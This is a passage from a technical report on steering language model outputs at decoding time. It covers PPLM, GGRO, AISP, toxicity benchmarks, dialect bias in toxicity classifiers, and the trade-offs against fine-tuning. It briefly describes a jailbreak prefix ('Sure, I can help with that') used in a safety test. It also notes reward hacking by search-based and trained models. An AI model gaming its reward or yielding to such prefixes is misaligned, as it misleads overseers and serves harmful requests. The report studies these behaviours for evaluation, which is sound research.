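A KL weight of 1 would come close to Bayes' rule but not match it, because PPLM takes the logarithm of an average score instead of averaging the logarithms. PPLM uses a weight of 0.01, which corresponds roughly to β = 0.01 and would raise the classifier's probability to the hundredth power. PPLM avoids this only because it stops after a few small steps, and the final mix pulls the result back a little more. The strength of the steering therefore depends on the step size, the number of steps, the KL weight and w. The developer has to choose these by trial, and no setting of them corresponds to Bayes' rule.

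The sentiment experiment gives some evidence that PPLM doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. For weighted decoding, Dathathri and colleagues followed Bayes' rule and multiplied each candidate token's probability by the same classifier's probability of the desired sentiment. This produced the right sentiment in 18.9% of texts, about the same as the base model's 19.3%, whereas PPLM reached 39.6%. If both methods approximated the same posterior, their results should have been similar. PPLM steers much more strongly than the classifier's probabilities justify under Bayes' rule, which may be useful when the classifier is weak.

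For word lists, sampling from the posterior would even be undesirable. The score is the probability that the next token is on the list, so conditioning on that at every step would produce a text made up entirely of listed words, much like the repeated "experiment". The fluent examples are fluent because PPLM stays far from the posterior.

PPLM's updates involve no randomness, so the probability q(yt) of every sampled token is known. Sequential Monte Carlo could therefore use PPLM as its proposal and correct the output with weights that account for the difference between q and the target. PPLM would have to stop sampling only from the ten most probable tokens, because weighting cannot restore a token that is never sampled. Each of the K partial texts would also need its own gradient updates at every token.

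### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

Lin and Zhang's method, Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), also uses gradients but changes tokens instead of activations, and only in a few places. It relies on earlier findings that models tend to go wrong where they are uncertain about the next token. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

−Σ π0(yt|x, y<t) · log π0(yt|x, y<t)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The threshold is 1.5 or 2.0, depending on the task. Four or five equally likely tokens would have an entropy of about 1.5 nats.

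The program always takes the most probable token until the entropy exceeds the threshold, which ends a segment. It then computes the gradient of a reward model's score with respect to the tokens in the segment. From this, it estimates which token at the start of the segment would raise the reward most, puts that "nudging token" there, and lets the base model write the rest of the segment again. After up to eight versions, it keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on. (The printed formula for choosing the token has a minus sign that would favour tokens expected to lower the reward. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts the method's stated aim.)

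Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model of the same size. In the safety test, each response to a harmful request already began with "Sure, I can help with that", a known way to get around a model's training to refuse. They also counted refusals of harmless requests and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
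|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.0 | 6.0 | 44.1 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3 | 0.4 | 52.5 |
| SEA | 42.2 | 2.0 | 49.9 |
| GGRO without gradients | 38.0 | – | 52.9 |
| GGRO | 26.2 | 3.6 | 54.0 |

The fourth row shows the results without the gradient, when the program still picks the best of several segments but the base model proposes them all. This selection alone accounts for more than half of the reduction in harmful responses, and the gradient accounts for the rest. On MMLU-Pro, the gradient added only about one percentage point, close to the variation between runs. The safety gain was also smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, where harmful responses fell from 67.8% to 59.4%. Li and colleagues' cascade reward sampling did almost as well in that setting, at 60.5%.

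SEA (Simple Energy Adaptation) is closer to real Langevin sampling. It adds both gradients and noise to the logits of a whole response, samples tokens from the result and has the base model repair the text. In Lin and Zhang's helpfulness test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave SEA's responses an average score of 7.34, compared with 8.03 for the base model's and 8.75 for GGRO's. Lin and Zhang attribute SEA's lower score to incoherent text, since tokens sampled from separately adjusted logits may not fit together.

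GGRO moves further from sampling. Lin and Zhang start from a Langevin-style rule that draws a token at random, with probabilities based on the gradient, but they always take the most probable token instead. Random draws often introduced words that did not fit, and in the ablation they raised the share of harmful responses from 26.0% to 29.7%. Because GGRO is deterministic, it gives one response per prompt. It can improve that response, but it doesn't approximate π*.

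At the threshold used in the safety test, nudging tokens made up 9.7% of the text. Raising the threshold until they made up 3.1% increased harmful responses to 38%. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, GGRO took 367 minutes, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64. GGRO was slower for short chat responses, where the lower threshold led to more frequent interventions, taking 252 minutes compared with 201.

### Searching the activations without gradients

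Other methods also change the activations, but only near the output. The vector that a language model computes just before its final layer is called a pre-logit. At each token, RE-Control adds a control vector to the pre-logit, which it finds by gradient ascent on a learned value function. Unlike PPLM's classifier, the value function predicts the reward of the finished response. However, it requires training, and *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida et al., 2025) notes that RE-Control's developers used 349,000 prompts to collect the training data.

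Kanai and colleagues' own method, adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), needs neither training nor gradients. At each position t, it adds a random vector vt to the pre-logit and then takes the most probable token. The full set of vectors, V1 to VT in capitals here to distinguish them from single draws, determines the whole response. To avoid confusion with the look-ahead value, write N for this set and p(N) for its initial distribution, normal with mean zero. The distribution that best balances reward against a KL penalty is then

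q*(N) ∝ p(N) · exp(r(x, y(N))/β)

where y(N) is the response that the noise N produces. This has the same form as the soft target, but with a different starting point. Sampling from q* would reweight the responses that the model gives when noise disturbs its most probable choices, which don't have the distribution π0.

The program can't sample from q* directly, so it approximates it with normal distributions whose means it adjusts. It generates n responses, scores them and moves the mean at each position to a weighted average of the noise vectors:

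ut ← Σ wi · vt,i

Here vt,i is the noise at position t in response i. The weight wi is approximately proportional to exp(r(x, yi)/β), with a correction for how far the mean has moved. The next round draws noise around the new means. In the main experiments, AISP ran 32 rounds of 32 responses and returned the best of all 1,024. With one round and β close to zero, AISP is best-of-n with noisy candidates.

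A single mean can be a poor summary because, if two very different responses both earn high rewards, the average of their noise vectors may produce neither. Little keeps the search close to the base model either. For numerical stability, Kanai and colleagues let the reference distribution follow the current mean almost completely, which shrinks the correction in the weights to a thousandth of its original size or less. Each further round can therefore increase the optimization pressure on the reward.

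Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with ordinary best-of-1,024 on three base models, two reward models and two sets of prompts. AISP had the higher average reward in all twelve combinations. With Llama-3-8B, the UltraRM reward model and the SHP prompts, the average rose from −2.38 to −1.39. They report improvements of up to about 40%, but the percentages mean little because adding a constant to every reward would change them without affecting the responses.

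AISP's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 compared the responses. AISP won more often than best-of-n in nine of the twelve settings, tied in two and lost in one. In the setting above, it won 51.3% of comparisons and lost 42.0%. Each figure averages three trials of 100 comparisons, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger gap in reward may partly reflect reward hacking, since AISP searches for what the reward model scores highly.

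AISP was behind best-of-n in the early rounds but overtook it later. Updating the means added only about 1% to the running time of a round, but the rounds must run one after another, whereas best-of-n can generate all its responses in parallel. Processing several prompts together reduces this disadvantage. With four prompts and eight responses per round, AISP took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-32. Grouping prompts of similar length reduced AISP's time to 7.38 seconds.

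## How well did these methods remove toxic text, and what was lost?

In PPLM's own detoxification test, toxicity fell sharply on adversarial prompts, but the effect on ordinary prompts was unclear. Other researchers soon compared it with rival methods on shared prompts, and toxicity became the standard test for decoding-time control. Most of these comparisons used GPT-2 or models of similar age, so their toxicity rates are a poor guide to current chat models. The differences between the methods, and the damage they did, are more informative.

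### Measuring the worst of 25 continuations

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of 100,000 prompts, made by cutting sentences from English web pages in half. The model continues each prompt for up to 20 tokens. The Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, then scores the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. A score of 0.7 is meant as a 70% chance that the text is toxic, not as a measure of how toxic it is.

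The benchmark has two measures, both based on 25 continuations of each prompt:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

For GPT-2, on prompts that are not toxic themselves, these measures are 0.51 and 48%. The 48% could arise even if few continuations were toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would be enough. Both measures rise with the number of continuations sampled per prompt, so two methods are comparable only if that number was the same for both.

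The classifier is imperfect too. Gehman and colleagues agreed with it on 88% of the 100 web documents they checked, but on only 80% of the 100 texts written by GPT-2.

### PPLM's changing rank

In the first comparison, the word ban covered a list of profanities and slurs. The vocabulary shift was a form of weighted decoding that gave each token a fixed, learned bonus or penalty. Further training continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 web documents with very low toxicity scores. Each cell gives the expected maximum toxicity, then the toxicity probability:

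| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 / 48% | 0.75 / 88% |
| Word ban | 0.48 / 43% | 0.68 / 81% |
| Vocabulary shift | 0.46 / 39% | 0.70 / 80% |
| Further training | 0.37 / 23% | 0.57 / 59% |
| PPLM (different settings) | 0.32 / 17% | 0.52 / 49% |

The word ban and the vocabulary shift treat a token the same way in every context, and they left most of the toxicity in place. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, steered or not, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were harmless and ended mid-sentence with a phrase such as "full of".

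PPLM appears to do best, but Gehman and colleagues tested it under different conditions. Because it was so slow, they drew only ten continuations per prompt, from a larger version of GPT-2, and sampled only from the ten most probable tokens. Without steering, that larger version had toxicity probabilities of 47% and 85% over 25 continuations, but these could be as low as 22% and 53% over ten. If the PPLM figures come directly from the ten continuations, much of its apparent gain may be due to having fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation.

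Liu and colleagues repeated the test when they introduced DExperts, here with a non-toxic expert and a toxic anti-expert. They drew 25 continuations for every method, using GPT-2 Large and non-toxic prompts. Perplexity is that of the generated text under a larger GPT-2. Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the length of the text, and time is in seconds per continuation:

| Method | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity | Time |
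|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 | – |
| Further training | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.80 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.82 | 0.186 |
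| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.334 |

PPLM made almost no difference to toxicity when given the same number of samples as the other methods, although Liu and colleagues used a step size ten times larger than in the earlier test. Other settings might have worked better, but each trial is slow. PPLM took about 270 times as long as the base model in this test, and about 70 times as long in the earlier one. PPLM would take 13 minutes to generate a 256-token text with GPT2-XL, and GeDi would take 24 seconds, based on Krause and colleagues' measurements.

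DExperts removed the most toxicity, with a moderate increase in perplexity. Most of the effect came from the anti-expert. Steering away from it, without using the non-toxic expert, reduced toxicity more than GeDi did but made the text less fluent and less varied. The non-toxic expert barely helped by itself. Even with experts trained for about three minutes on a dataset that included only 650 toxic comments, DExperts roughly matched GeDi. Applied to GPT-3 Ada, it lowered the toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%.

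The gap was much smaller when people compared single continuations. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. That is expected when most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless anyway. The benchmark measures the worst of 25 continuations, which suits a developer who worries about rare failures but exaggerates the difference a typical user would see.

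GeDi's high perplexity may partly reflect its recommended settings, which Liu and colleagues used. These include a penalty on repeated words, which can raise perplexity without making the text worse to read. In Krause and colleagues' own test, people rated 100 texts from each system. GeDi lowered the average toxicity of GPT2-XL from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, while linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 4. All systems in that test used the repetition penalty and always chose the most probable token, so the result may not carry over to random sampling.

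### A simple filter, and what people thought of the high scores

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested whether a simple filter could compete with other methods. Their base model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large set of web pages. The filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the lowest-scoring one. This is rejection sampling with best-of-4 as the fallback.

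They also tried PPLM, and a model trained from scratch on the 22% of the C4 documents with the lowest Perspective scores. The table gives the toxicity probability:

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Filtered training data | 17% | 41% |
| Filtered output | 5% | 31% |
| All three together | 1% | 8% |

The output filter removed toxic text far better than PPLM did, and it sampled at most four continuations for each one it returned. It also did better than training on filtered data. It was less effective on toxic prompts because the base model rarely continues them harmlessly.

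With scores this low, Welbl and colleagues asked whether further reductions were still meaningful. They had people rate 300 continuations from each system, deliberately including many with high Perspective scores. On average, human and automatic ratings fell together, so the methods reduced toxicity. Raters also saw little difference between the systems in grammar, clarity or consistency with the prompt.

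The agreement did not hold for continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75. Raters found far fewer of these toxic than the scores predicted, and the gap grew as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these high-scoring texts were false alarms. This is probably the effect already described for rejection sampling, where a larger share of the text a classifier flags is harmless as toxic text becomes rarer.

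Mentions of identity groups were especially common among the false alarms. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the score at that point might mostly be removing harmless text about gay people. Welbl and colleagues also describe other sources of error. Cutting a continuation off after 20 tokens can split a word and leave what looks like a profanity, and Perspective was built for forum comments, not language model output.

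### Whose language became less likely

The researchers next looked at how detoxification affects the language of particular groups. They measured loss, the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives to existing text. A higher loss means the model has become less likely to write such text.

Training on filtered data raised the loss on every group of texts, but by different amounts. The loss rose more for Wikipedia sentences about female actors than for those about male actors, although the base model had almost the same loss on both (3.414 and 3.412). Among ethnic groups, the increase was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which had the lowest loss under the base model. The training filter therefore created new differences between groups and widened an existing one between tweets in African American English and tweets in what the literature calls White-aligned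 English.

Those results come from filtering the training data. For a form of output filtering that keeps the best of several samples, the increase in loss was between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group, which looks reassuring. Welbl and colleagues show why it isn't. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it cannot raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than

ln(1/ε) / n

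Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts about female actors and nothing else. The loss on a 100-token text of this kind rises by at most 0.046 per token, but if such texts were rare to begin with, the system now produces them almost 100 times less often. A small difference in loss between groups is therefore not evidence that a filter is fair, though a large one is evidence of bias.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested decoding-time methods more directly. (This is not the group that added safety filters to BlenderBot.) They applied PPLM, GeDi, further training and best-of-10 filtering to GPT-2 medium. They mainly used harmless tweets in African American English, each paired with an equivalent in White-aligned English. The content of each pair is roughly the same, so a difference in perplexity mostly reflects the dialect.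 They also used 1,000 harmless tweets that mention a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

All the methods that could be measured this way raised perplexity on harmless text, and raised it more for the dialect and the identity mentions. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. Because this difference compounds with every token, PPLM reduces the probability of a 20-token tweet with identity mentions by a factor about 1.7 million times larger than for a White-aligned tweet of the same length.

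GeDi showed the most extreme loss in modeling African American English. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent text in White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's exponent ω, this ratio grew to almost 400. They set ω to 0.3 for their main comparison because the recommended value of 30 made the perplexity nearly infinite.

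A large exponent ω can make a mild bias in the classifier work almost like a ban. Suppose the classifier gives one phrasing a 90% chance of being non-toxic and the same thought in another dialect 80%. With ω = 1, the second phrasing's odds relative to the first fall by 11%. With ω = 30, it becomes 34 times less likely relative to the first, and this can happen again at the next token.

Xu and colleagues left output filtering out of the perplexity test because, they argued, it acts after decoding and so has the base model's perplexity. This isn't strictly right, since filtering changes the probabilities of the texts a system produces. But given the bound above, perplexity would probably have shown little anyway.

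Crowdworkers compared 30-token continuations from each method, including filtering, with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English. Every method reduced toxicity, but filtering did so only weakly because GPT-2 rarely continued a toxic prompt harmlessly. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and they rated every method except further training less fluent. Ratings were worse for the African American English prompts, especially for relevance, where annotators preferred GeDi only half as often as they did for White-aligned prompts.

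These results may be compatible with the small quality differences that Welbl and colleagues found, because their prompts came from ordinary web text and they did not test GeDi. When most of the text is in standard English, average quality can stay almost constant even if speakers of one dialect get clearly worse text.

### A fault in the target

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also attack minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often in text that is correctly labelled toxic. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat both the dialect and those words as signs of toxicity.

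Independent evidence suggests that the automatic scores exaggerate differences between dialects. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and found an automatic toxicity probability of 72% after African American English and 59% after White-aligned English. Human raters, however, gave the continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. After detoxification, the automatic figures were 22% and 14%, while the human ones were 0.02 and 0.04. The human averages are imprecise, with 100 samples per setting, but they don't support the gap in the classifier's scores.

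In the terms used earlier, this is a wrong target because it gives too little probability to harmless text in African American English, and a better sampler would not correct that. The filtering result fits this reading. Best-of-10 only chooses among texts that GPT-2 produced by itself, but those it chose also drifted off topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

The target causes only part of the damage. Some of GeDi's continuations were close to nonsense, which suggests that steering this strongly also makes the text incoherent. Part of the loss on tweets may also arise because the classifiers learned from news comments, which read differently. A lower ω or a more accurate sampler could reduce the incoherence. Removing the bias is harder, and Xu and colleagues note that training methods for doing so were still far from perfect in 2021.

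### Newer models and an evaluator that changes

Perspective's developers update it, so the same text can get a different score a few years later, which makes it risky to copy old results into new tables. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists GPT-2 Large with a toxicity probability of 25.4%, beside PPLM at 51.8%, GeDi at 21.7% and DExperts at 12.8%. The last three figures match those of Liu and colleagues, whose unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 52.0%. If all four figures came from one experiment, they would mean that PPLM doubles toxicity and GeDi hardly reduces it. The paper's own method, which estimates the look-ahead with a simpler statistical model of text, scored 1.5%. That is far below its 25.4% baseline, but we can't tell from the table how far it surpasses DExperts.

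Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, avoid this problem by rerunning and rescoring all the baselines. They test GPT-2 Large and three newer but still small models: Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B. For the newer models, they use versions without safety training, which are more likely to write toxic text.

Saglam and Kalogerias's method, TIDE, leaves decoding unchanged and alters the embeddings of the prompt. It adds random noise to them and uses the resulting changes in the continuation's toxicity score to estimate which direction lowers it. It usually takes fewer than four steps and stops once the score falls below 0.5. TIDE needs no gradients from the model and no trained guide, and they report that it gave the best balance of toxicity and quality in most settings. The evaluation used three continuations per prompt at a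 sampling temperature of 0.1, so its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, which used 25 continuations per prompt.

As with ARGS, a good final score is weak evidence of quality if the same model both steers and grades the text. Saglam and Kalogerias justify the threshold of 0.5 by citing its 88% agreement with human raters. That figure is for web documents, but their use is closer to the text written by GPT-2, for which agreement was 80%.

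Results for older methods also vary with the base model. *UniDetox* (2025) tested several of them on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, which date from 2022 and 2023. The effect of DExperts differed more between models than that of the paper's own method, which trains each model on text distilled from GPT-2 XL and had the best results on all three. A safety instruction placed before the prompt had a limited effect on OPT, failed on the other two and made the output much less varied. This result may not apply to current chat models, which developers train to follow instructions.

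*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still uses those three models, along with GPT2-XL. It evaluates toxicity, language modelling and accuracy on other tasks. A method could do well on all three measures and still make harmless text in one dialect much less likely, as the tests of 2021 showed. Classifiers newer than those tested in 2021 may be less biased, but a lower average toxicity score is not evidence that they are.

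## When is it better to change decoding than to fine-tune the model?

The decoding-time methods that did best in the toxicity tests need extra computation for every response, whereas fine-tuning does most of its computation once, during training. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same target π* as the decoding-time methods, so the choice depends on how much computation each method needs, what access to the model is available, and how close each method gets to the target in practice.

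### Where the costs meet

Let F be the compute used for fine-tuning and k the compute the decoding method uses per response, both measured in ordinary responses. A fine-tuned model uses 1 per response, so the decoding method uses less compute in total until it has generated F/(k − 1) responses. If fine-tuning takes as much compute as a million responses and rejection sampling accepts one draw in four, the totals are equal at about 333,000 responses. At an acceptance rate of 1 in 152, they are equal at about 6,600.

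Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, give a figure for a real training run. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family this way took about 1.75 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so a 500-token response takes 8 × 10^12, and the training run cost as much as 2.2 million responses. With a reward model of the same size, best-of-4 would use up that amount after about 310,000 responses and best-of-64 after about 17,000. A busy chat service would get there quickly. (The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting preference data, unsuccessful training runs and training the reward model.)

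The calculation applies to each preference separately. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, best-of-n needs only a new reward model, while fine-tuning requires training the language model again. If a hundred customers each want different behaviour, fine-tuning a separate model is worthwhile only for those who request enough responses. Decoding also lets a developer use more computation on one important prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model has to trade off accuracy across all prompts.

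*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists further advantages, including less need for labelled data and less damage to what the model already knows. The advantage in labelled data is doubtful for most methods in this report, because a reward model or attribute classifier usually needs such data too. Less damage to the model's knowledge is more convincing, since the weights stay the same, although strong steering can still make the text worse.

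### What each method needs from the model

| Method | Access to the base model | Usable through a commercial interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, best-of-n, uniform race | Complete responses | Yes |
| QAlign (described below) | Continuations of a partial response | If the interface accepts a partial response |
| FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts, ARGS, VGB | Next-token probabilities and control over the next token | Only if the interface provides both |
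| TIDE | Input embeddings | Not through a text interface |
| RE-Control, AISP | Activations near the output | Not through a text interface |
| PPLM | Cached activations and gradients | Not through a text interface |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Only if the provider offers training as a service |

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that decoding-time methods often need access to the model's internals, which rules out many closed models. Even when an interface returns token probabilities, a program that chooses every token itself may have to send 500 requests for a 500-token response.

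With open weights, every method in the table is available, but anyone who downloads the weights can also skip them all and sample from π0 directly, because decoding-time alignment is part of the program that runs the model. A developer who releases weights therefore can't rely on it to prevent misuse. Fine-tuned behaviour stays in the downloaded model, although a determined user can train it away. On a hosted service, the provider runs the decoding program, so users cannot switch it off.

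### Comparisons at equal compute and equal KL

Faria and Smith compared DPO with a decoding method of their own, QAlign, which needs neither token probabilities nor the maximum reward. QAlign starts with an ordinary response y, picks a position in it at random, and has the base model rewrite everything from there on. It accepts the new response y′ with probability

min(1, exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/β) · |y|/|y′|)

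where |y| is the number of tokens in y. If it rejects y′, it keeps y and tries again. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The base model's probabilities cancel because the base model also writes the proposals, and the length ratio corrects for longer responses having more positions to choose from. In the toy case with β = 0.5, QAlign always accepts a change from unsafe to safe and accepts the reverse 13.5% of the time.

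In the long run, the responses follow π*, but successive responses share their beginnings, so it can take many steps to move away from a bad opening. QAlign returns the most common answer among these approximate samples from the posterior or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others.

The test compared QAlign, applied to the Tülu 3 model before preference training, with the DPO version of Tülu 3 on mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following. The DPO model's answers were also chosen by a vote over many samples. At equal computation per question, QAlign made fewer errors on average than the DPO model. It also did better than best-of-n and a vote among independent draws weighted by exp(r/β). The comparison counts only computation at test time, so it leaves out training for both DPO and QAlign's reward model.

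This is good evidence that decoding can compete with DPO on questions with definite answers, where voting works well, but it is weaker evidence for ordinary chat. Faria and Smith also report a 57% increase in average accuracy over a single response, but that increase includes the benefit of voting.

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derive a limit on how often any sampler, trained or not, can beat the base model at a given KL divergence from it. The best sampler weights each response by exp(c · u), where u is the response's reward percentile and c sets the strength. Best-of-2 wins 66.7% of comparisons, while the best sampler at the same divergence wins 67.6%, and the gap is smaller for larger n. So if the aim is to win comparisons under a given reward model, and no single response is very likely, fine-tuning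 can hardly improve on best-of-n at equal KL, and its only advantage is that it can produce similar responses with less computation.

Trained models did worse than this limit. Gui and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on dialogue and summarisation with DPO and a related method, IPO. When these models won about as often as the best alternatives, their responses were nearly twice as long as before training. The estimated KL divergence barely reflected this change, so two models with the same estimated KL can still behave very differently. Because the same reward model labelled the training data and judged the results, the experiment can't show which method is more prone to reward hacking.

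Fine-tuning can also have the coverage problem. Huang and colleagues note that guarantees for training on a fixed set of responses also depend on how well the base model covers good responses. Training that repeatedly samples from the updated model has an advantage, because responses that were once rare can become common enough to learn from.

### Training the results into the weights

A developer can also use a decoding method to produce training data. Fine-tuning on accepted samples raises the average of log π(y|x) over responses from π*, which is equivalent to lowering KL(π*‖π). With enough data and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning produces π*. In the toy case with the hard target, the trained model would start with A 75% of the time and always end safely. It would need one draw per response instead of an average of 1.67, and could display each word immediately.

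Real training has limited data. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on the best of eight responses, it improved only marginally. Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst response. Under best-of-n, the log-probability of the best response rises relative to that of the worst by an average of

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is 18.1 nats for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model towards this number, so there is no KL penalty to tune. Training on this difference alone has a loophole, because the model can lower the probability of both responses as long as the worse one falls further. The probability then has to go elsewhere, and it tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN closes the loophole by also training the model to make the best response likely. It won more often than DPO and IPO for a given change in length, and came closer to real best-of-n.

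Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a model to imitate best-of-n through reinforcement learning. As before, let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the base model scores no higher than y. If ties are negligible, best-of-n gives y a probability proportional to

π0(y|x) · F(y)^(n−1)

This is a soft target with reward log F(y) and β = 1/(n − 1), so the usual training methods apply. The reward is −4.6 for a response at the first percentile, −0.69 at the median and −0.01 at the 99th. It penalises bad responses heavily and hardly distinguishes between good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it less vulnerable to reward hacking, but that seems unlikely to help when n is large, because β is then very small. With n = 1,000, the factor multiplying a response's base probability is still about 8,400 times larger at the 99.9th percentile than at the 99th.

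Training on best-of-n samples lowers KL(πn‖π), where πn is the best-of-n distribution and π is the model being trained. This pushes the model to cover everything best-of-n might return, and can spread its probability too widely. Lowering KL(π‖πn) instead concentrates the model on the responses that best-of-n is most likely to return, and can reduce their variety. BOND combines the two objectives, which lowered both divergences in a summarisation test with n = 8.

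With a large n, each training sample would take a lot of compute, so BOND works in rounds. The better of two draws from a best-of-2 sampler has the same distribution as best-of-4, and ten rounds of doubling give best-of-1,024. Reaching a divergence of 10 nats takes at least 60,000 draws per response with ordinary best-of-n, but only about 16 rounds of doubling if the model matches its target perfectly in each round. The practical version, J-BOND, replaces separate rounds with a slowly moving average of the model's weights. For each prompt, it samples one response from the model in training and two from the model with the averaged weights.

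On Google's open model Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence than the standard reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. This compares two training methods, using the same reward they were trained on. Google also used J-BOND for the Gemma 1.1 models, so the approach works outside small experiments.

The trained model is less flexible than best-of-n. A user can no longer choose n for each request, and changing the reward model requires retraining. J-BOND also keeps moving away from the base model as training continues, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Training for too long leads to reward hacking, as too large an n does, but the trained model has this behavior in its weights.

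### When rejection becomes too expensive

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling problem where rejection sampling can become impractical. Developers often train a model against a cheap automatic judge and have experts check only a few responses. Samples from the base model are a poor choice for these checks if the judge makes its worst mistakes on responses that the base model rarely writes.

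Their solution, envelope sampling, considers every reward that differs from the judge's by a limited amount. It gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that a model optimised for any of these rewards would give it. To sample from this distribution, the program draws from a model already trained against the judge and accepts a response with probability

w(y) · exp(−S/β)

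S limits how much the judge's error can vary between responses. The weight w(y) lies between 1 and exp(S/β) and is higher for responses that the trained model rarely writes.

The number of draws can therefore grow exponentially with S/β. In a simulation with only five possible outputs and β = 0.5, rejection sampling would need about 240,000 draws per accepted sample for S = 7, and 13 million for S = 9. In a larger set of 486 simulations, the expected number ranged from 1.02 to 2.5 × 10^45. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the judge's reward plus a bonus of β · log w(y). The soft target for this new reward is exactly the envelope distribution. The bonus never exceeds S, so a factor of exp(S/β) in the number of draws corresponds to only a modest change in the reward.

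Training still has to find that target. Natural-gradient ascent, an optimisation method, came within a total variation distance of 0.01 of it in every simulation. A version of the common optimiser Adam that estimates gradients from samples, as developers more typically do when training language models, succeeded in all runs at β = 2 but in only 81 of 486 at β = 1/6. The simulations also had few enough possible outputs to list them all. In principle, training should be the better choice in this case, but Dandapanthula and colleagues say that a practical version for language models has yet to be demonstrated.

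With real text they used rejection, and set S so that the sampler accepted about 80% of draws. A small model wrote notes on medical consultations, and the judge rewarded completeness, even when the note invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight checked notes, and DPO then trained the writer against the corrected judge. The reference scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from doctors:

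| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| From the base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| From the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The choice of notes clearly mattered, but the reweighting may not have, because Dandapanthula and colleagues found that unfiltered samples from the judge-trained model were also enough for this task. They expect the envelope to help more when the judge overrates several kinds of rare response by different amounts.

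### What to do when an output classifier fires

A hosted service can run a classifier on the model's responses, whether or not it has fine-tuned the model. If the classifier flags a response, the service can stop, send the request to another model, or sample a new response.

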